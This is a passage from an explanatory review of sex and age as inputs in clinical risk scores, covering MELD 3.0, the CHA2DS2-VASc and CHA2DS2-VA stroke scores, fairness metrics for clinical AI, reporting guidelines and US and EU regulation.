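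Among taller candidates, women were still at a disadvantage (0.92, 95% CI 0.89 to 0.96). Height alone could explain this. Most women in that group are probably only a little over 166 cm, while many of the men are much taller, so comparing the sexes within the group partly compares heights. Wide age bands cause the same problem.

A term for sex can correct a risk estimate that is too low for women in general, but it doesn't directly solve the problem of finding a liver small enough for a short candidate. It can help indirectly, because a woman who gets more offers is more likely to be offered a liver that fits. After the term was added, women's rate of receiving one of the first five offers for a liver rose by 25% relative to men's, and their gain in transplants was largest among shorter candidates (odds ratio 1.47, 95% CI 1.19 to 1.83). But short men get no extra points, and tall women get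 the same 1.33 points as short women.

The official figures by body size fit this explanation. Plasencia divided candidates into six groups by body surface area, which depends on height and weight. The smallest candidates received transplants at 61% of the rate of the largest in both the year before MELD 3.0 and the year after, although the rate rose in every group. The gap by height narrowed. Candidates 151 to 156 cm tall went from 70% to 83% of the rate of those 176 cm or taller, presumably because most candidates in the shorter group are women.

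Adding height to MELD would cause a different problem. The score is meant to estimate the risk of death, and height did not predict death among men. Points for height would therefore make some risk estimates less accurate to correct an obstacle that arises later, when donors and recipients are matched by size. Cafarella reports that the committee intends to address size matching in the allocation rules. Di Napoli and colleagues instead cite work suggesting that one or two extra points for the shortest candidates would be enough to reduce deaths.

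### A stroke score that lost its point for women

CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke risk score for people with atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and age 65 to 74, and two points each for an earlier stroke and age 75 or over. Women get one more point. CHA₂DS₂-VA is the same score without the point for being female.

The point for female sex in CHA₂DS₂-VASc reflects older studies in which women with atrial fibrillation had more strokes than men. Doctors also gave women anticoagulants less often. The 2024 European guidelines endorsed CHA₂DS₂-VA, which omits sex, where no locally validated alternative exists. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* (Lam, Romiti and colleagues, 2025) quotes the guidelines' two reasons, that including gender complicates practice and that it leaves out people who are non-binary,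 transgender or taking sex hormones. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* notes that the recommendation rests on expert consensus. MELD 3.0 deals with the second concern while keeping sex as an input. Clinics record a "sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation", which can differ from birth sex, for example in a patient on hormone therapy.

#### Finland, where the excess risk faded

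The best evidence for dropping the point for female sex comes from Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*. They studied 144,879 Finns newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation between 2007 and 2018, and followed each patient for up to a year, stopping earlier if the patient started an anticoagulant. Women had a higher risk of stroke than men in 2007 but little or no excess risk by 2018.

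They compared the scores with the net reclassification index, which for this purpose sorts patients into three risk categories:

reclassification index = net share of stroke patients who move up a category + net share of other patients who move down

In 2007–2008, the index for dropping sex was −0.118 (95% CI −0.137 to −0.099), so the version with sex was better. In 2017–2018 it was +0.070 (95% CI 0.048 to 0.087), and the version without sex was better.

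Changes in treatment may explain part of this shift. The share of patients who left the study because they started an anticoagulant rose from 20% in 2007–2008 to 68% in 2017–2018. If doctors by then gave anticoagulants to most high-risk women, the women who remained untreated would have been at unusually low risk. The extra point could then look unnecessary because it had helped get high-risk women treated. Men's treatment changed too, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

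#### The comparisons of 2025

Three studies published in 2025 covered other populations. Lam and colleagues used GLORIA-AF, an international registry in which 82% of patients took anticoagulants. Romiti, Vitolo and colleagues analysed a European cohort in *Atrial fibrillation and female sex*. In *Stroke risk of females versus males in asian patients with atrial fibrillation*, Chao and Chen analysed untreated patients in Taiwan diagnosed between 2000 and 2021.

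| Study | Patients | AUC or C-statistic, with / without sex | Reclassification | Women's event rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues, everyone | 21,260 | 0.638 / 0.639 | No clear difference | 1.14 (0.85 to 1.53) |
| Lam and colleagues, no anticoagulant | 3,747 | 0.660 / 0.646 | No clear difference | 1.86 (1.03 to 3.33) |
| Romiti and colleagues | 10,080 | 0.605 / 0.603 | Better with sex | 1.24 (0.89 to 1.74), treated patients |
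| Chao and Chen | 495,569 | No clear difference since 2014 | Better with sex | 1.13 to 1.26, depending on the year |

The last column gives rates of ischaemic stroke, except in the European cohort, where it also includes other clots. The first three figures are adjusted for other risk factors, but the Taiwanese ones do not appear to be, and some of the excess in Taiwan reflects women's higher scores on the other items.

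The Taiwanese excess lasted throughout the two decades, unlike the Finnish one. A point that is no longer needed in one country may therefore still improve predictions in another.

### Why similar discrimination does not settle the matter

The clearest example is in the second row of the table, where the two scores had similar AUCs among patients without anticoagulants, yet women had 1.86 times the stroke rate of men with the same other risk factors. The interval around that ratio is wide, but an AUC could not have shown women's higher rate.

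The extra point affects the AUC only through pairs of a woman and a man. It helps when the woman has the stroke and hurts when the man does, and the two effects can cancel. Suppose 16,000 untreated patients fall into four equal groups:

| Group of 4,000 | Strokes | Risk | Score without sex | Score with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with one risk point | 40 | 1.00% | 1 | 1 |
| Men with two | 80 | 2.00% | 2 | 2 |
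| Women with one | 50 | 1.25% | 1 | 2 |
| Women with two | 100 | 2.50% | 2 | 3 |

Women's risk is a quarter higher than men's at every level, and the AUC is 0.585 with or without the extra point for being female. But if doctors treat everyone who scores at least 2, all 8,000 women qualify for treatment when the score includes sex, and only 4,000 do when it doesn't. Without treatment, the other 4,000 would have 50 strokes. Whether they should all be treated depends on how much harm bleeding from the treatment would do, which net benefit, unlike the AUC, can take into account.

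An auditor therefore needs the observed stroke rates of women and men at each score, especially near the treatment threshold. In the Taiwanese results, when the point for sex was left out, women who scored 0 had 0.81 times the stroke rate of men with the same score, and women who scored 1 had 0.88 times the rate. At scores of 2 to 8, women's rate was 1.04 to 1.11 times men's. The extra point thus raises women's scores at the low end, where their risk is lower than men's, and fits better at higher scores, where most patients already qualify for treatment.

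*Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* (Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in British data on 126,428 patients without anticoagulants. Dropping sex from the score improved reclassification by 11% among patients at low risk and worsened it by 7% among those at high risk, but the high-risk patients still scored high enough for treatment. So a reclassification index calculated over all patients, like the ones from Europe and Taiwan, can favour keeping sex even if dropping it leads to better treatment decisions.

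Even where women have a higher risk, a whole point for female sex may overstate it. *Female Sex Is Not a Uniform Risk Factor in Atrial Fibrillation* matched 240,294 women aged 75 or over, who had one additional risk factor, to the same number of men. The women had about one extra stroke per 952 patients.

Dropping the point for female sex could still leave some women untreated. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* found that, among patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke, 11 of 81 women scored 1 or less without the point, compared with 1 of 80 men. This is a gap in sensitivity, and the study cannot show how many women with equally low scores never had a stroke. In an older group (mean age 80), *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* found that only 3.2% of women scored below 2 without the point.

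The change also matters less where doctors already followed the 2020 guideline that Yoo and colleagues examined, because its higher threshold for women cancels the extra point they receive.

### What comparisons by sex could and could not foresee

Before MELD changed, comparisons by sex had found a real error and a plausible cause for it. Comparisons by sex in the simulations that Cafarella reports also predicted equal transplant rates for women and men, and the rates were nearly equal in the first year. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* likewise concluded, from data on past patients in Spain, that MELD 3.0 and a rival score, GEMA-Na, would both correct women's disadvantage.

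The simulations did not, however, predict that the gain would shrink within about a year. Comparing women with men also could not separate the part of the gap due to creatinine from the part due to body size, because women differ from men in both. Separating the two required data on height and kidney function as well as sex.

Comparisons by sex for the stroke score showed that women's excess risk varied with the decade, the country and the patient's other illnesses. They could not show how doctors would prescribe without the point for female sex, because every patient in these studies was treated while it was still in general use. Even with the point, women were less likely than comparable men to receive anticoagulants, with odds ratios of 0.90 in GLORIA-AF and 0.79 in the European cohort. Lam and colleagues suggest that the point may have reduced undertreatment by drawing doctors' attention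 to women's risk.

The two changes also affect men differently. Livers are scarce, so extra points for women move some men down the waiting list, and an error in the sex term harms one sex or the other. Taking a point away from women does not change men's treatment with anticoagulants, which are not scarce. If removing the point leads doctors to treat fewer women who need anticoagulants, women's excess risk could return, and a later comparison by sex might seem to justify restoring the point.

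## What published studies report and what the rules require

Anyone can check whether the liver and stroke scores use sex, because their formulas are public. For most machine learning models, readers depend on what the developers publish.

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers. Sex or gender was among the attributes of interest in 241 of them, and age in 141. Only 62 papers (13.3%) stated whether the model received such attributes as inputs.

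That count covers every attribute that might be linked to bias, including race and skin tone, so it includes no separate figure for age and sex. The figure is low partly because 145 of the papers used images, and image models usually don't receive these attributes as inputs. But even if all 62 papers were among the other 322, they would make up only 19% of that group. Papers on models such as random forests more often stated whether the attribute was an input, while deep learning papers more often tested whether the model could predict it.

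Of the 435 papers that used group fairness measures, 346 compared performance, mostly through figures such as accuracy or sensitivity, and only 14 considered calibration. A gap in sensitivity can arise simply because a model uses sex as an input and the base rates differ between the sexes. If a paper does not report whether sex was an input, readers cannot tell whether this could explain a gap.

### Highly cited models and commercial products

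Nearly all highly cited risk models use sex, but their developers rarely discuss fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 23 highly cited articles on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. Six of the cardiovascular articles (26%) and two of the COVID-19 articles (9%) built separate models for women and men. In total, 41 of the 45 articles either built separate models or used sex as an input. None of the 45 evaluated a fairness metric.

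That last result covers only "fairness metrics", by which the reviewers mean measures such as equalised odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates. They found that authors fairly often compared AUCs by sex or race but seldom discussed what the differences meant for fairness. The reviewers searched in November 2023 and selected articles partly by citations, so the results may not represent ordinary or more recent studies.

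Few studies of commercial products report even simple subgroup comparisons. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both subgroup sizes and the product's performance in those subgroups, by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. More recent studies were not clearly more likely to report subgroup performance (odds ratio per year 1.04, 95% CI 0.96 to 1.13), and neither were manufacturer-sponsored studies.

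Performance by age was especially hard to interpret. Of the 67 studies that reported it, 27 did not give the number of patients in each age group, so readers could not judge how much of any difference between age groups might be due to chance.

An overall figure says little about a subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculate the worst performance that it could conceal:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of cases

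One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% across studies in which about 47% of patients were women. If women also made up 47% of the cases, the product's sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%, if all the missed cases were women. The possible range is wider for smaller groups. If patients over 80 made up 14% of cases, a product could miss all of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%.

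Asking manufacturers for a breakdown would not always help, because many test samples are too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study of tuberculosis detection in which 10% of patients have the disease needs about 2,800 patients to compare the sexes. They suspect that 14 of 21 tuberculosis data sets are too small for this.

### Sixty-three measures of fairness

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. More than half (33) required a threshold that divides patients into high and low risk.

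Matos and colleagues first ask whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable standard. If they are, an auditor can compare the model's performance between groups, as most of the measures do. If the records may reflect unequal care, the reviewers consider it more appropriate to compare only the model's predictions. The simplest such measure is statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that the model flags.

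Statistical parity does not rely on the doubtful labels, but it cannot show whether they are wrong. In the example of 2,000 people, the aware model flags 50% of men and no women at the 20% threshold, whether or not doctors have missed half of women's cases. Matos and colleagues advise using statistical parity cautiously and only for groups with the same risk, which rules out most comparisons by age.

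Conditional statistical parity compares the share of people flagged in each group among those who are alike in some legitimate factor, such as other illnesses. The next table shows the reviewers' advice on several measures and the results for the two example models, which assume complete records.

| What the auditor compares between women and men | Advice of Matos and colleagues | Which model looks less fair |
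|---|---|---|
| AUC | Recommended, together with calibration | Neither, unless a gap of 0.017 counts |
| Average predicted and observed risk | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group | Blind |
| Sensitivity | Use with caution, together with the false-positive rate | Aware |
| Share flagged | Use with caution, if the groups have the same risk | Aware |
| Share flagged among people with the same marker level | Recommended, if the factor and the attribute do not interact | Aware |
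| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended, if the clinical purpose is clear | Blind, because it lowers women's net benefit and leaves men's unchanged |

Even the recommended measures therefore do not lead to a single conclusion about fairness. The absence of fairness metrics from the 45 highly cited articles also looks less serious, because Matos and colleagues consider the widely used equalised odds inadvisable and advise caution with sensitivity, precision and the share flagged. An article that compared calibration and AUC by sex could have been more informative than one that reported equalised odds.

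Including sensitive attributes can narrow the gap in predictions. Matos and colleagues cite models that predicted whether glaucoma patients would need surgery within a year, using records of nearly 40,000 people. The gap between the sexes in how often the models predicted surgery was 0.134 without sensitive attributes and 0.038 with them. This is the opposite of what happens in the example of 2,000 people. Perhaps other inputs had pushed one sex's predictions up and the added attributes offset this. A developer who removes sex to equalise predictions could therefore widen the gap.

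The reviewers also question whether equality should be the goal. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, because performance can vary naturally between groups and a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 may have different clinical consequences from a fall from 0.70 to 0.60. The Boston model's AUC of 0.85 among patients over 80 was low enough relative to the overall figure to trigger a warning, but it might meet such a minimum. Someone would still have to set the minimum, and a minimum AUC would not detect predicted risks that are uniformly too low for one sex.

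### Guidelines for reporting and appraisal

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. The checklist has 27 items, some in several parts. Authors should define all the model's inputs and explain how they chose the initial ones. They should also describe anything they did to make the model fair, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

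Authors who follow the checklist will report age and sex as model inputs in one place and as evaluation subgroups in another. No item requires them to say that an attribute used for the audit was also an input, or to report how the model performs without it. The Boston researchers named age and sex as inputs and gave confidence intervals for each age band and sex, as the checklist requires, but readers still cannot tell how the use of age affected the results for the oldest patients.

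The checklist is more helpful on label bias. Authors should state whether the outcome was assessed in the same way across social and demographic groups. The answer could reveal that doctors tested women less often than men. Authors should also describe any known health inequalities between groups.

Collins and colleagues do not tell developers how to build a model, so their checklist puts no direct pressure on developers to remove an input. In its glossary, however, they list age and sex as examples of predictors but define fairness as a property of models that "do not discriminate" against people based on attributes such as age and sex. A reader could take this definition to mean that a fair model must not use age or sex as inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness.

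*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models, with 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation. Its glossary lists age and sex both as examples of predictors and as characteristics relevant to fairness, with no comment on the overlap. It defines fairness by whether a model disadvantages groups, and algorithmic bias as unequal effects "without a justified reason". Under these definitions, using sex as a predictor is not unfair in itself, and an assessor has to consider how the model affects women and men.

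Neither guideline guarantees that authors will comply. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a system for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, which should make it easier to compare reporting between fields. A paper could still score well without connecting its use of age or sex as a model input to its use of the same attribute to define evaluation subgroups.

### Laws and regulators

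Several American and European rules also affect the use of age and sex, some by addressing a model's inputs and others by addressing its results. Most of the AI-specific provisions date from 2024. American and European authorities proposed changes to some of them in late 2025, so the text now in force may differ from the original.

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule adopted in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to tools that support clinical decisions, including simple scores and AI. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these attributes, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

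The rule does not require hospitals to remove the input or evaluate subgroups. But a search for tools that use a given input can miss tools that cause harm by leaving it out. A hospital searching for tools that use sex would find MELD 3.0, the corrected version, and miss MELD-Na, which omits sex and ranked women too low. The general ban on discrimination applies to both versions.

This could encourage developers to drop an input without checking the effect. If a vendor removes age and sex from a product, the product is less likely to appear on a hospital's list, and the duty to search does not require anyone to compare its predictions before and after the change. A hospital could avoid the problem by also auditing tools that lack these inputs.

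**A federal certification rule for health record software**, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), adopted in early 2024, requires developers of certified software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it, including whether a tool uses sex, date of birth, race or certain other attributes as inputs. They must also disclose how the tool's developers tried to ensure fairness and give measures of its fairness in test data. Users can therefore see in one place how an attribute is used as an input and in fairness testing, which the TRIPOD+AI checklist does not ensure.

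A disclosure requirement gives developers less reason to remove an input than a duty to reduce risk does, though some may still prefer to report that they use no sensitive attributes. The rule does not require developers to compare a model with and without these attributes. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals may no longer be able to rely on them.

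**The Food and Drug Administration** focuses on results. Its nonbinding guidance on medical devices, including a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, recommends that manufacturers evaluate performance in subgroups such as age and sex. Walston and colleagues point out that approval shows that a product works for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also do not have to publish the evidence they submit.

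Under this approach, removing an input does not exempt a product from a subgroup comparison, so developers have less reason to remove one. The choice of measure could still give them a reason to do so. In the example of 2,000 people, a company could equalize sensitivity by dropping sex as an input, and a reviewer who looked only at sensitivity would see an improvement.

European data protection law restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include health, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Developers still need a legal basis for using a hospital record, because it is health data.

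The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This permission concerns audits and matters much more for race than for age or sex, which developers can usually analyse without it. Neither the restriction on special categories nor this exception gives developers much reason to leave out age or sex. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to more systems and delaying the duties for high-risk ones.

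#### Fairness measures as legal tests

Discrimination law could create stronger pressure if developers translate it into a single measure. In the United States, some researchers connect the law on disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that harm a protected group, with the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Matos and colleagues caution that meeting the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the law. Almost any useful model that predicts death in hospital would fail the rule across age bands, because far more old patients than young ones are at high risk.

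The reviewers regard conditional statistical parity as consistent with European non-discrimination law. A model that uses sex fails this measure whenever women and men with the same legitimate factors fall on different sides of the threshold. The result therefore depends on whether sex can itself count as a legitimate factor. If a developer assumes that it cannot, the simplest way to pass is to remove sex from the model. In the example, removing it equalises the share flagged at each marker level, but only by sending more women for unneeded tests.
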